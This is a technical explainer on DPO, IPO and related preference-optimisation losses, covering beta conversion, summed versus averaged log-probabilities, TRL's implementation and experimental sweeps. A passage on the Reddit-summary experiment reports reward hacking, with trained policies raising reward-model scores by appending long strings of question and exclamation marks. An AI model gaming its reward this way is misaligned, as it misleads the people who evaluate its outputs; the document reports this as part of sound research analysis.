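|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 1 |

β therefore controls the IPO policy across its whole range, but at β = 0.1 the two optima are nearly the same in terms of probability. IPO keeps a policy close to the reference only if β is large enough.

The next experiments used three actions and a policy with one parameter per action. The researchers trained each policy for 18,000 steps with Adam, a standard optimiser, using a learning rate of 0.01 and nine pairs per step. They repeated every run with 10 random seeds, and the results varied very little. In the first dataset, a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, once each. DPO converged to always choosing a at every β, while IPO kept a mixture when β was large. Solving for the minimum of the IPO loss gives probabilities for a, b and c of about 45%, 32% and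 23% at β = 1, and 96%, 3% and 0.1% at β = 0.1.

The second dataset was meant to show what happens to an action that never wins. The paper lists its two comparisons as a beating b and b beating a, which must be a misprint, because both actions would then have a win. The description fits a dataset in which a beats b, b beats c, and a is never compared with c. DPO reduced the probability of the action that never wins to zero at every β, while IPO reduced it by an amount that depended on β. This case matters more in practice, because many responses in a small dataset appear once and lose.

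A larger version had 1,000 actions that judges liked equally, so the ideal policy was the uniform reference. The dataset contained only 1,000 random comparisons, so about 230 actions can be expected to appear only as losers by chance. DPO pushed such actions down to probabilities of around e⁻⁵⁷, and raising β hardly helped. IPO came close to the uniform policy when β was large. In a follow-up with 100 actions and between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, both methods approached the right answer as the data grew, so DPO's problem in these experiments was a shortage of comparisons. IPO needed only a fraction as many as DPO.

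The last experiment had four actions and preferences that ran in a circle among the first three:

| Probability that row beats column | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| y₂ | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| y₃ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| y₄ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

At β = 0.1, IPO favoured y₄, which beats every other action, and DPO favoured y₁. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues say DPO favoured y₁ because the logit magnifies its 99% win rate over y₂.

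That explanation does not fit the table if all pairs are equally frequent. With equal frequencies, each action's predicted number of wins equals its actual number at the minimum of the DPO loss, so the action with the most wins gets the highest reward. That action is y₄, which also has the highest average logit, 0.82 against 0.60 for y₁. DPO's preference for y₁ must therefore depend on something else, such as uneven sampling, a small number of labels or incomplete training. The paper does not say how often each pair appeared. The experiment is poor evidence that the logit itself selects the wrong action.

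None of these experiments trained a language model. They ran on a machine with four processor cores, and the paper leaves language models to future work. The paper still concludes that the experiments are enough to prove that IPO is better suited to sampled preferences. They do show that the DPO optimum may not depend on β. Later experiments address whether language-model training gets close enough to that optimum for this to matter.

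### Does the argument apply to real training runs?

The simplest reply is that developers stop training long before any margin becomes infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept early stopping as an additional form of regularisation. But one stopping point has to suit every pair. Fisch and colleagues analyse a toy model that ignores word order and find that the chosen response's probability falls fastest when the two responses are similar. A developer who stops early enough to protect those pairs may undertrain the model on pairs whose responses differ more.

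Another reply is that the sigmoid loss's gradient vanishes as the margin grows. Under plain gradient descent on a single pair, once βΔ is large, each further increase of 1/β in the margin takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the last. The margin has no limit, but its growth soon becomes negligible. A larger β slows growth at smaller margins, so β can still affect the result. In Kruzhilov's runs on a language model, a larger β led to smaller margins, even though the optimal margin for a pair with one label is infinite at every β.

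In the bandit experiments, shrinking gradients had little chance to slow the updates, because Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's recent size. Its steps therefore stay sizeable when all gradients shrink together. At a learning rate of 0.01, 18,000 steps can move each parameter by up to about 180, enough to reduce any action's probability to practically zero. In a language model, the pairs that still have large gradients help determine Adam's scaling, so a saturated pair has less influence on the update.

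The proof also assumes that training can change each margin separately. A language model uses the same parameters for all pairs, so raising one margin can lower another. Suppose a dataset contains 100 pairs so similar that the model cannot distinguish them, and 80 of the labels favour one kind of response. The pairs then act as a single pair with p = 0.8, and the best margin at β = 0.1 is 13.9 instead of infinity. Sharing parameters can thus partly make up for the lack of repeated labels.

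This protection depends on conflicts between pairs. If some change to the parameters can raise every margin at once, the loss still has no finite minimum. Fisch and colleagues think this is likely in practice, because the policy may have billions of parameters, far more than the number of pairs, and most pairs have only one or a few labels. Sharing parameters between pairs also causes problems. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), DPO then finds the closest approximation to the true reward that the model's parameters can express. That approximation can reverse the order of preferences, lower the overall reward and depend on how often each pair occurs in the data.

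Ordinary RLHF appears to face the same problem, since its reward model uses the same logistic loss and would also need infinite rewards to fit unanimous labels. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that RLHF is protected because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps it from fitting the labels fully and keeps its rewards finite. If the gap between two rewards stops at 3, the optimal margin is 30 at β = 0.1 and 3 at β = 1, so β still controls the margin. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit before policy training.

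Fisch and colleagues build on the same idea. They first train a reward model, then use a squared loss to match βΔ to the difference between its scores for the two responses. They describe IPO as a special case in which the chosen response always scores 1 and the rejected one 0, which matches the standard target up to a factor of two. With a trained reward model, the target is still finite but varies from pair to pair. At β = 0.1, a score difference of 0.2 gives a target margin of 2, and a difference of 1.5 gives a target of 15.

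## Converting beta between the two losses

Switching from the sigmoid loss to the IPO loss while keeping β at 0.1 changes how far the policy must move to minimise the loss. If judges prefer one response with probability 0.8, the margin that minimises the loss falls from 13.9 to 3. Dividing β by four removes most of the difference, but only while margins are small or preferences are weak.

### A family of loss functions

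*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats both losses as cases of one formula, the average of f(βΔ) over the preference pairs. The function f is convex, meaning its slope never decreases.

The derivation starts from classification. A reward model predicts which of two responses a judge will prefer, and the prediction is right if the preferred response has the higher reward. Counting mistakes gives a loss of 1 when the reward difference is negative and 0 when it is positive. Gradient descent cannot use this loss because it is flat on both sides of zero. Statisticians therefore use curves that slope downwards through zero, and replacing the reward difference with βΔ turns any such curve into a preference loss.

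The logistic curve gives DPO, a squared curve gives IPO, and the hinge from support vector machines gives sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), another method from 2023. Calandriello and colleagues note that Liu and colleagues refined SLiC into this version by adding the reference model. The original SLiC also had a supervised term, which Tang and colleagues leave out.

Their list contains six curves. With z = βΔ, the last column gives the value of z that minimises p · f(z) + (1 − p) · f(−z), the average loss when judges prefer one response with a probability p between 0.5 and 1:

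| Curve | f(z) | Conversion factor | Best z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | 1/2 | logit(p) |
| Squared (IPO) | (z − 1)² | 1 | 2p − 1 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − z) | none | 1 |
| Exponential | e⁻ᶻ | 1 | logit(p)/2 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | 1 | 2p − 1 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + eᶻ)² | 1/2 | logit(p) |

All six curves slope downwards at zero. If f is also convex and smooth, a standard result in classification theory shows that the best margin is positive whenever p is above 0.5. The losses that meet these conditions therefore favour the same response and differ only in how much probability it should gain. The result does not cover the Savage loss, which is not convex because its slope decreases everywhere below z = −0.69.

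### The expansion around a margin of zero

Every margin is zero when training starts, so the behaviour of f near zero determines the first updates. For small margins, a second-order Taylor expansion gives:

E[f(βΔ)] ≈ f(0) + f′(0) · β · E[Δ] + ½ · f″(0) · β² · E[Δ²]

Tang and colleagues call the term with E[Δ] "preference optimization". Because f′(0) is negative, this term falls as the margins grow. They call the term with E[Δ²] "offline regularization", since it is smallest when every margin is zero. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) compares the preference term to a reward signal and the regularising term to a KL penalty. The second comparison is loose, because the regularising term uses pairs from the dataset, while the KL divergence uses the policy's own samples.

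The first term grows in proportion to β and the second in proportion to β², so a larger β gives the regularising term more weight. Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero shows where the two terms balance:

Δ = |f′(0)| / (f″(0) · β)

The squared loss (β′Δ − 1)² has its minimum at Δ = 1/β′. The two minima coincide when:

β′ = β · |f″(0)/f′(0)|

The ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)| is the conversion factor. Tang and colleagues derive the same formula in an appendix by completing the square. One intermediate line puts the average inside the square when it should be outside, but the result is correct.

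For the logistic loss f(z) = −log σ(z), the derivatives are f′(z) = −σ(−z) and f″(z) = σ(z) · σ(−z). At zero these are −1/2 and 1/4, so the conversion factor f″(0)/|f′(0)| is 1/2. A sigmoid loss with coefficient β therefore initially behaves like (β′Δ − 1)² with β′ = β/2.

The standard IPO loss has its target at 1/(2β′) instead of 1/β′, so β′ must be half as large again, or β/4. Writing out the expansion of the sigmoid loss confirms this:

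−log σ(βΔ) ≈ 0.693 − βΔ/2 + β²Δ²/8 = (β²/8) · (Δ − 2/β)² + 0.193

When the margin is near zero, the sigmoid loss is approximately a squared loss with a target margin of 2/β. At β = 0.1 the target is 20, and the standard IPO loss has the same target at β = 0.025.

The formula gives no useful conversion factor for the hinge loss. The hinge is a straight line near zero, so f″(0) = 0 and the formula gives β′ = 0. This implies an infinite target for Δ, but the hinge loss stops changing at Δ = 1/β.

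### Different ways of writing the IPO loss

Converting a published β requires knowing which form of the squared loss the source uses. Tang and colleagues use (βΔ − 1)². *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* uses (βΔ − 0.5)², which has the same target as the standard form. A β of 1 in the first paper therefore corresponds to a β of 0.5 in the second.

The forms also differ in the size of their gradients. This table lists the β that matches a sigmoid loss at β = 0.1, along with the gradient with respect to the margin at the start of training:

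| Loss | Matching β | Target margin | Gradient at Δ = 0 | Value at the matching β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log σ(βΔ) | 0.1 | 20 (approximate) | −β/2 | −0.05 |
| (Δ − 1/(2β))² | 0.025 | 20 | −1/β | −40 |
| β(Δ − 1/(2β))² | 0.025 | 20 | −1 | −1 |
| (βΔ − 0.5)² | 0.025 | 20 | −β | −0.025 |
| (βΔ − 1)² | 0.05 | 20 | −2β | −0.1 |

The four squared losses have the same minimum, but their initial gradients differ by a factor of up to 1,600. Kruzhilov points out that β has opposite effects on the initial gradients of the sigmoid loss and the standard IPO loss. Halving β halves the sigmoid gradient and doubles the IPO gradient.

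The conversion therefore matches the balance between the two terms but not the size of the update. With plain gradient descent, a developer who switches from the sigmoid loss at β = 0.1 to the standard IPO loss at β = 0.025 would also have to divide the learning rate by 800 to get the same first step. Adam largely cancels constant factors like this.

Tang and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest loss is also the best policy under the usual KL penalty, for a reward function that minimises the same f. β weights the penalty in every case, but the units of the reward depend on the loss. With the logistic curve, rewards are log-odds if the Bradley–Terry model holds. With the squared curve, Tang and colleagues describe them as a constant plus the win rate against the dataset's responses. That description is exact for (z − 0.5)², but (z − 1)² gives twice the win rate, so converting β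 from the logistic loss means dividing it by four for the first form and by two for the second.

### Checking the rule against the best margins

The expansion describes the start of training. The best margins for a pair of responses test the rule at the end, if training gets that far. They are logit(p)/β for the sigmoid loss and (2p − 1)/(2β) for the standard IPO loss:

| Probability p | Sigmoid, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 | Ratio | IPO, β = 0.025 |
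|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 13.9 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 12.0 |
| 0.99 | 46.0 | 4.9 | 9.4 | 19.6 |
| 1 | infinite | 5.0 | infinite | 20.0 |

The IPO margin is (p − 0.5)/β at every p. When p is close to 0.5, logit(p) is about 4(p − 0.5), so the factor of four is the rate at which log-odds change with probability when judges are evenly split.

At p = 0.8, the converted IPO loss gives a margin within 14% of the sigmoid margin, but at p = 0.99 it gives less than half. Matching the sigmoid margin at p = 0.99 would take an IPO β of about 0.011, which would more than double the IPO margins for weak preferences. No positive β matches it at p = 1. Multiplying β by a constant cannot make the two losses agree at every p, because the sigmoid margin is proportional to the log-odds, which have no upper limit, while the IPO margin depends on the probability itself, which cannot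 exceed 1.

β converts exactly between some other pairs of losses. The best margin for the exponential loss is half that for the logistic loss at every p, so doubling β in the logistic loss gives the same optimum as the exponential loss. The Savage and logistic losses have the same optimum at the same β.

The last row applies to every pair with a single label, so for ordinary datasets the rule describes only early training, unless similar pairs with conflicting labels lower the effective p.

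In one of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the squared loss did best at a β of about 1 and the logistic loss at about 10. This roughly tenfold gap is wider than the factor of two that the expansion gives for their form of the loss. Strong preferences would widen the gap in this direction, but the expansion alone is not enough to establish that they caused it.

### More than two responses

When a prompt has more than two responses, the IPO optimum still has an explicit formula, in which each margin is a difference in win rates divided by β. Chen and colleagues show that the DPO optimum is generally defined only implicitly, by the condition that each response's predicted win rate, averaged over the opponents in the dataset, equals its actual win rate.

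When preferences are weak, z is small and σ(z) is about 0.5 + z/4, so this condition gives margins of four times the difference in win rates, divided by β. The factor of four therefore holds for any number of responses, as long as both losses use the same data and no response is much better than another.

Strong preferences cause an extra problem here, because pairs from the same prompt can need different factors. Suppose that three responses have Bradley–Terry rewards of 5, 1 and 0 and that the dataset contains many comparisons between responses sampled uniformly. At β = 0.1 the best margins are:

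| Pair | Sigmoid | IPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 5 against reward 1 | 40 | 4.1 | 9.8 |
| Reward 1 against reward 0 | 10 | 1.6 | 6.3 |

If the two weaker responses were the only ones in the dataset, their ratio would be 4.3. Adding the strong response raises this ratio, because both weaker responses nearly always lose to the strong one, which brings their win rates closer together. The sigmoid margin between them stays at 10 because it depends only on their own rewards.

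*Margin Adaptive DPO*, which criticises IPO's uniform target, sets the threshold between amplified and dampened pairs at a reward difference of 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, judges prefer the better response 62% of the time at that difference. Dividing β by four moves the threshold to a difference of 2 in the sigmoid loss's units, which corresponds to a preference rate of 88%.

However, this comparison uses IPO's target for a single label but a reward difference that the sigmoid loss could recover only from many labels. If both losses use the same repeated labels and the same β, IPO's best margin for a pair of responses is smaller than the sigmoid loss's at every p above 0.5.

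### The curves away from zero

Changing β stretches a loss curve along the margin axis, and changing the learning rate in effect stretches it vertically. Neither can make two differently shaped curves match. The next table compares three losses with the same initial gradient. The sigmoid loss has β = 0.1, and the standard IPO loss has β = 0.025 with its gradient divided by 800. The hinge loss has β = 0.05, so it goes flat at IPO's target margin of 20.

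| Margin Δ | Sigmoid gradient | Scaled IPO gradient | Hinge gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −0.088 | −0.100 | −0.050 |
| 0 | −0.050 | −0.050 | −0.050 |
| 5 (running example) | −0.038 | −0.038 | −0.050 |
| 10 | −0.027 | −0.025 | −0.050 |
| 15 | −0.018 | −0.013 | −0.050 |
| 25 | −0.008 | +0.013 | 0 |
| 50 | −0.0007 | +0.075 | 0 |

Up to a margin of about 10, or βΔ = 1, the sigmoid and IPO gradients differ by no more than 7%, because the sigmoid loss has no third-order term at zero. At a margin of 15 the IPO gradient is about a third smaller than the sigmoid gradient, and beyond 20 the two have opposite signs. The sigmoid loss then continues to raise the margin by smaller and smaller amounts, while the IPO loss pulls it back towards 20. The hinge loss has a constant gradient until the margin reaches 20 and no gradient after that, so it does not reverse an overshoot.

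Both β and the length of training affect whether a run stays in the range where the rule works. Kruzhilov models a run with the sigmoid loss as stopping once a pair's gradient falls below a fixed tolerance τ. The pair then ends at βΔ = log(β/τ − 1), which grows slowly with β. At β = 3.7τ, βΔ is 1, and a converted IPO loss still has nearly the same gradient as the sigmoid loss. Above β = 8.4τ, βΔ is more than 2, and a converted IPO loss would lower the margin.

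Tang and colleagues group their six losses by how they behave at large margins. With the logistic, exponential and Savage losses, the gradient always acts to increase the margin, but it fades as the margin grows. With the squared, truncated quadratic and hinge losses, the gradient vanishes or reverses, which regularises more strongly at a given β. (The paper gives the condition for this second group as f′ ≤ 0, but the description requires f′ ≥ 0.) Tang and colleagues conclude that the logistic loss needs a higher β than the squared loss for the same level of regularisation, which agrees with the conversion factor.

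The factor alone is not enough to convert β, as the exponential curve shows. Its factor is 1, the same as the squared curve's, but its best margin grows without limit as p approaches 1. When Tang and colleagues measured KL divergence at large β, the exponential curve behaved like the logistic curve.

They also repeated Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' bandit problem, in which a beats b, b beats c and a beats c. At β = 1, the three losses that keep falling as Δ grows led to a policy that always chose a, and the other three did not. Minimising (Δ − 1)² makes the probability of a 56%, compared with 45% for the standard IPO loss at the same β. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses reach zero once Δ is 1 for both a over b and b over c, which makes the probability of a about 67%.

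Tang and colleagues add that the logistic loss should behave reasonably in practice because real preferences are almost never deterministic, but this doesn't help much when a dataset has only one label per pair.

The curves also differ for pairs with very negative margins, which often have wrong labels. The hinge and logistic gradients are bounded there, while the exponential gradient grows much faster than the squared one. The Savage gradient shrinks towards zero, so training largely ignores these pairs. This fits the Savage loss's reputation for being robust to outliers, but it also means that the loss hardly corrects the policy when the label is right and the policy's ordering is badly wrong.

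## Summing or averaging log-probabilities over a response

Converting β from one loss to the other works only if both losses use the same units for the margin. Some implementations sum the token log-probabilities of a response, and others average them. Averaging divides the margin by roughly the response length, so β has to rise by about the same factor to have the same effect.

### The running example with 20 and 30 tokens

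Suppose the chosen response in the running example has 20 tokens and the rejected one has 30:

| Response | Tokens | Log-ratio, summed | Log-ratio, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 20 | +2 | +0.1 |
| Rejected | 30 | −3 | −0.1 |
| Margin | | 5 | 0.2 |

Both columns describe the same policy and have the same IPO target, since 1/(2β) = 5 at β = 0.1 however the code computes the margin. With summed log-ratios, the pair's margin is exactly on target, so the pair no longer affects training. If the log-ratios are averaged instead, the margin is only 4% of the way to the target, and the gradient has barely changed from −10 at the start of training to −9.6.

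Reaching an averaged margin of 5 would take a drastic change. The chosen response has a log-probability of −42 under the reference, or −2.1 per token. Since a log-probability cannot rise above zero, the averaged log-ratio of this response cannot exceed 2.1. The other 2.9 per token would have to come from the rejected response, whose probability would be multiplied by e⁻⁸⁷. The summed margin would then be 129, the smallest that gives an averaged margin of 5.

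The sigmoid loss has no target margin, but averaging delays its saturation. At β = 0.1, averaging lowers βΔ from 0.5 to 0.02 and raises the pair's weight from 0.38 to 0.495, close to the 0.5 that every pair has at the start. With averaging, both losses push all margins upwards at a nearly constant rate, and β does little to limit the increase.

Raising β to 2.5 fixes both problems, because the IPO target becomes 0.2 and βΔ returns to 0.5. This is a 25-fold increase, which happens to match the average length of the two responses. The factor is exactly n when both responses have n tokens, but when their lengths differ it depends on how much each log-ratio contributes to the margin, so no single β makes the averaged loss match the summed one across a whole dataset.

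### A fixed change per response or per token

With summed log-ratios, β sets how far training should move a whole response. With averaged log-ratios, it sets how far training should move each token. The IPO targets for pairs of equally long responses show the difference:

| Tokens in each response | Summed, β = 0.1: total margin | Per token | Averaged, β = 2.5: total margin | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
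| 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.2 |

Averaging therefore lets the total log-probability of a long response change much more. The KL divergence is also a total over the whole response, so it can grow with length even though β stays the same.

Summing has a different weakness, which is that the loss can reward the policy for changes that depend only on length. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.1 in both responses. The summed log-ratios in the example become −2 and −3, which gives a margin of 1, although the policy has learnt nothing that separates the two responses. The averaged margin is 0. If the chosen response were the longer one, the same change would give a negative summed margin.

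Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a guide to reproducing published methods with the company's tools, presents averaging as a remedy for this length bias in DPO. It also lists LD-DPO, a compromise that fully counts tokens up to the length of the shorter response and multiplies the log-probabilities of the rest by a factor α between 0 and 1. With the suggested starting value of α = 0.5, the margin in the example falls from 5 to 4.5 if the rejected response's log-ratio is spread evenly over its tokens. LD-DPO still sums log-probabilities, so β keeps roughly its usual scale.

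### How TRL came to average for IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on bandit problems, where each response is a single action, so the sum equals the average. Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, who include Gheshlaghi Azar, point out in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (2024) that the IPO paper did not discuss which to use for text.

The people who implemented the loss had to choose between summing and averaging. TRL, the open-source library that contains Hugging Face's DPO trainer, added an IPO loss in version 0.7.5 through pull request 1022 (a proposed change to the code), according to the release notes headed *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss*. Version 0.7.11 corrected the IPO loss, which then gave consistent results in new experiments, according to the notes headed *DPO important fixes*. Grinsztajn and colleagues trace the averaging to pull request 1265. The sigmoid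 loss still used sums, so the meaning of β now depended on the loss and, for IPO, also on the library version.

In a September 2025 copy of its documentation, Hugging Face still described the IPO loss as averaged "as per the paper", which conflicts with Grinsztajn and colleagues' account. The same entry gave the target margin as 1/β, although the standard target is 1/(2β).

The documentation for version 1.10.0 no longer mentions averaging under IPO. It now defines β there only as the coefficient in the IPO paper, so a developer can't tell from it whether the loss uses summed or averaged log-probabilities. The sigmoid loss has a separate averaged version, `sigmoid_norm`. Hugging Face traces it to an experiment in the paper on SimPO, a method that uses averaged log-probabilities without a reference model, and to Tülu 3, an open recipe for training models after pretraining. Methods that average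 need a larger β, so PyTorch's documentation for its SimPO loss gives a typical range of 2.0 to 2.5.

TRL's default β is 0.1 for every loss. In a version that averages log-probabilities for IPO, changing only the loss type from `sigmoid` to `ipo` also changes the margin from a sum over tokens to a per-token average. Converting β for IPO then means dividing it by four and multiplying by the response length, which gives about 0.6 for 25-token responses and 7.5 for 300-token responses. Leaving β at 0.1 makes the target margin 6 times too large in the first case and 75 times too large in the second. Comparing the two losses at the same β in such a version therefore mixes the effect of the loss with the effect of averaging.

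Users can also go wrong by following the configuration that Hugging Face suggests for reproducing the IPO paper. It leaves β at the default and sets the learning rate to 0.01, the value from the bandit experiments, which is 10,000 times the DPO trainer's default.

### Deriving the averaged loss

Supervised fine-tuning normally averages log-probabilities over tokens, which needs no special justification because the loss is linear in the log-probability. The sigmoid and squared losses are not linear, so dividing by length inside them changes the optimisation problem. Grinsztajn and colleagues investigated which problem the averaged losses solve.

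They define an averaging operator F, which turns a policy π into a new distribution:

Fπ(y|x) = π(y|x)^(1/|y|) / Z_F(x)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response, and Z_F(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The numerator is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For a three-token response with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, it is the cube root of 0.0125, or 0.23. (Over responses of unlimited length Z_F would be infinite, so the definition needs a maximum length.)

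Next, they average the reference model, apply the usual formula for the optimal policy to the result, and undo the averaging. The optimal policy π* then satisfies:

Fπ*(y|x) = Fπ_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z′(x)

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = (β/|y|) · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) combines the normalising constants and cancels from reward differences, as in the derivation of DPO, so any loss based on a difference in rewards can use averaged log-ratios. The step in the IPO derivation that replaces win rates with recorded labels also still holds with averaging, because it only requires the margin to be a difference between two numbers, each depending on one response.

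Grinsztajn and colleagues incorrectly write that undoing the averaging gives a policy proportional to π(y|x)^|y|. This holds only if all responses have the same length, since the normalising constant must also be raised to the power |y|. The error does not affect the loss.

The derivation shows what β means after averaging. It still weights a KL penalty, but the penalty now compares the averaged versions of the policy and the reference. Solving for the log-ratio of the whole response gives:

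log-ratio(y) = |y| · (r(x, y)/β − log Z(x))

Two responses with the same reward thus get different log-ratios if their lengths differ. With β = 2.5, log Z(x) = 0 and a reward of 0.25, a 20-token response has an optimal log-ratio of 2 and becomes 7.4 times as probable as before, while a 40-token response has one of 4 and becomes 55 times as probable. When r/β is below log Z(x), the longer response's probability falls more. Grinsztajn and colleagues therefore call the optimisation length-agnostic and the final solution length-aware.

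### The experiment on Reddit summaries

Grinsztajn and colleagues compared the two conventions by training Llama 2 7B to summarise Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned it on human-written summaries, then trained a reward model on human preferences between summaries. The reward model matched the human choice on about 72% of held-out pairs. They used it to label the better summary in each training pair and to score the summaries that the trained policies wrote.

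All runs lasted two epochs, or about 1,200 steps, with Adam, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and 128 pairs per step. In the sweep, the researchers scored 128 generated summaries every 100 steps and chose the β with the highest final reward:

| Loss | Values of β tested | Best β, summed | Best β, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.01 to 1 summed, 0.1 to 10 averaged | 0.1 | 3 |
| IPO | 0.003 to 0.3 summed, 0.01 to 1 averaged | 0.01 | 0.3 |

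The main text describes the averaged methods' best β as ten times the original, but the values in the appendix give a factor of 30 for both losses. The generated summaries were roughly 40 to 60 tokens long for most of training, so β should increase by about the same factor. Neighbouring values in the sweep were about three times apart, so 30 was the closest factor available.

The researchers then repeated training at each method's best β and scored 1,024 summaries every 100 steps. With averaging, the reward rose more slowly, reached a higher peak and settled at about the same level as without it. Models trained with averaging produced shorter summaries at first, but by the end of the second epoch their summaries were longer than those from models trained with summing.

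Part of that growth was reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without improving its answers. Some summaries ended in long strings of question and exclamation marks. Grinsztajn and colleagues saw this with every method and found it more pronounced with averaging, although the worst example they print, with hundreds of these marks, comes from ordinary DPO. Several summaries printed for the averaged methods describe the wrong post. The researchers do not comment on this, which could be a mix-up in the appendix or a failure of the models.

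When the researchers left out the last half epoch, where most of the hacking occurred, the averaged methods achieved higher rewards at the same length. This is the main evidence for averaging, and it depends on stopping early. It also comes from one model and one dataset of short texts, and the same reward model labelled the training data and scored the results. Grinsztajn and colleagues suggest that averaging might make a good β easier to reuse across datasets with different response lengths, but they did not test this.

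### The tenfold gap between DPO and IPO

The best β for DPO was ten times the best β for IPO, both with and without averaging. The expansion around a margin of zero predicts a ratio of four, because Grinsztajn and colleagues write the IPO loss as (βΔ − 0.5)², which has the standard target.

The sweep is too coarse to distinguish the predicted fourfold gap between the best DPO and IPO β from the observed tenfold gap. From the best DPO values, the fourfold rule gives an IPO β of 0.025 for sums and 0.75 for averages. The nearest tested values are 0.03 and 1, and the best-scoring values were one step lower, at 0.01 and 0.3. If reward rises to a single peak and then falls as β increases, each true optimum could be about three times higher or lower than the best tested value. The true ratio of DPO β to IPO β could then be anywhere from about 1 to 100, even before allowing for noise in the scores.

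A gap wider than fourfold would still be plausible, because the reward model always ranks a given pair the same way and strong preferences widen the gap. Tang and colleagues' sweep also gave a wider gap than the expansion predicts, but neither result isolates the cause.

### Finding out which convention a codebase uses

The first logged loss does not reveal whether an implementation sums or averages, because every margin starts at zero under both conventions. The loss function may not reveal it either. In the code that Lambert prints, the function receives one number per response, so any division by length has already happened elsewhere. Logged metrics can also mislead. Hugging Face describes one as the average log-probability of the tokens in the chosen response, which could mean an average over tokens or over examples.

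A more reliable test compares the loss with a calculation by hand:

1. Choose a preference pair whose responses have different lengths. Load a trained checkpoint as the policy and the starting model as the reference, so that the margin is not zero.
2. Turn off dropout and label smoothing, set β to 0.1, and have the trainer compute the loss for this pair alone.
3. Run both models on the same text outside the trainer and record the log-probability of every response token. Compute the margin once from sums and once from averages.
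4. Put both margins into the loss formula and see which result matches the trainer's.

For the running example, the results would be:

| Loss at β = 0.1 | Summed | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| −log σ(βΔ) | 0.474 | 0.683 |
| (Δ − 1/(2β))² | 0 | 23.04 |
| (βΔ − 0.5)² | 0 | 0.2304 |

If neither result matches, the trainer may be scaling the IPO loss differently or counting different tokens. Token counts commonly differ because the total includes prompt tokens, the end-of-response token is missing, or the text has been truncated. By default, TRL truncates the combined prompt and response to 1,024 tokens, so it is safest to test with a short pair.

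## How beta and the learning rate together decide how far the model moves

Hugging Face describes β as controlling deviation from the reference model, with a higher β meaning less deviation. An older version of its *TRL documentation* states that the reference model is ignored as β approaches zero. Both statements fit the optimal policy. But a training run starts at the reference model and takes a limited number of steps, and with the sigmoid loss, β also scales those steps. At a fixed learning rate, a very small β can therefore leave the model almost unchanged.

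### How one step changes the margin

In plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step subtracts the gradient of the loss, multiplied by the learning rate η, from the model's parameters. For the sigmoid loss on a single pair, that gradient is −β · σ(−βΔ) times the gradient of the margin. If g is the length of the margin's gradient, one small step changes the margin by about:

η · g² · β · σ(−βΔ)

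The factor g appears twice because a longer gradient makes the step longer and also makes the margin respond more strongly to it.

At the start of training, σ(−βΔ) is one half for every β, so only the product ηβ matters. Cutting β from 0.1 to 0.001 then has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by 100. Later the two changes have different effects, because β also determines the margin at which the loss saturates. A smaller β makes the margin grow more slowly but for longer, so whether the final margin is larger or smaller depends on the length of the run.

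### The HelpSteer3 sweep

Kruzhilov tested this in August 2026 by training Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, on about 36,000 human preference pairs from the HelpSteer3 dataset. The runs used plain SGD with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, 24 pairs per step and six epochs. The main comparison used five random seeds for each of four values of β.

The first logged gradients were proportional to β, as the formula predicts. The average gradient divided by β was constant to within about 2% across a twentyfold range of β, from 0.0005 to 0.01.

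The final KL divergence did not follow the common reading. Kruzhilov estimated it by sampling eight responses to each of 256 held-out prompts, and reported it per token:

| β | Final KL per token |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 |

The model stayed closest to the reference at the smallest β and moved furthest from it at β = 0.002. These movements are large. An average log-ratio of 0.83 per token adds up to about 166 over a 200-token response.

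The β = 0.01 runs had larger KL divergence and gradients at first, but the β = 0.002 runs overtook them on both measures after the third epoch. The two effects of β should produce this reversal, since a larger β gives a faster start but earlier saturation.

### A model with a stopping tolerance

Kruzhilov explains the rise and fall with the stopping model mentioned earlier, in which a pair stops moving once the size of its gradient falls below a tolerance τ. Setting β · σ(−βΔ) equal to τ and solving for Δ gives the final margin:

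Δ = log(β/τ − 1)/β

The formula gives a positive margin only if β is greater than 2τ. The gradient is largest at the start of training, when its size is β/2, so if β is 2τ or less, the gradient is no larger than the tolerance τ from the first step. Kruzhilov calls this range of β the dead zone.

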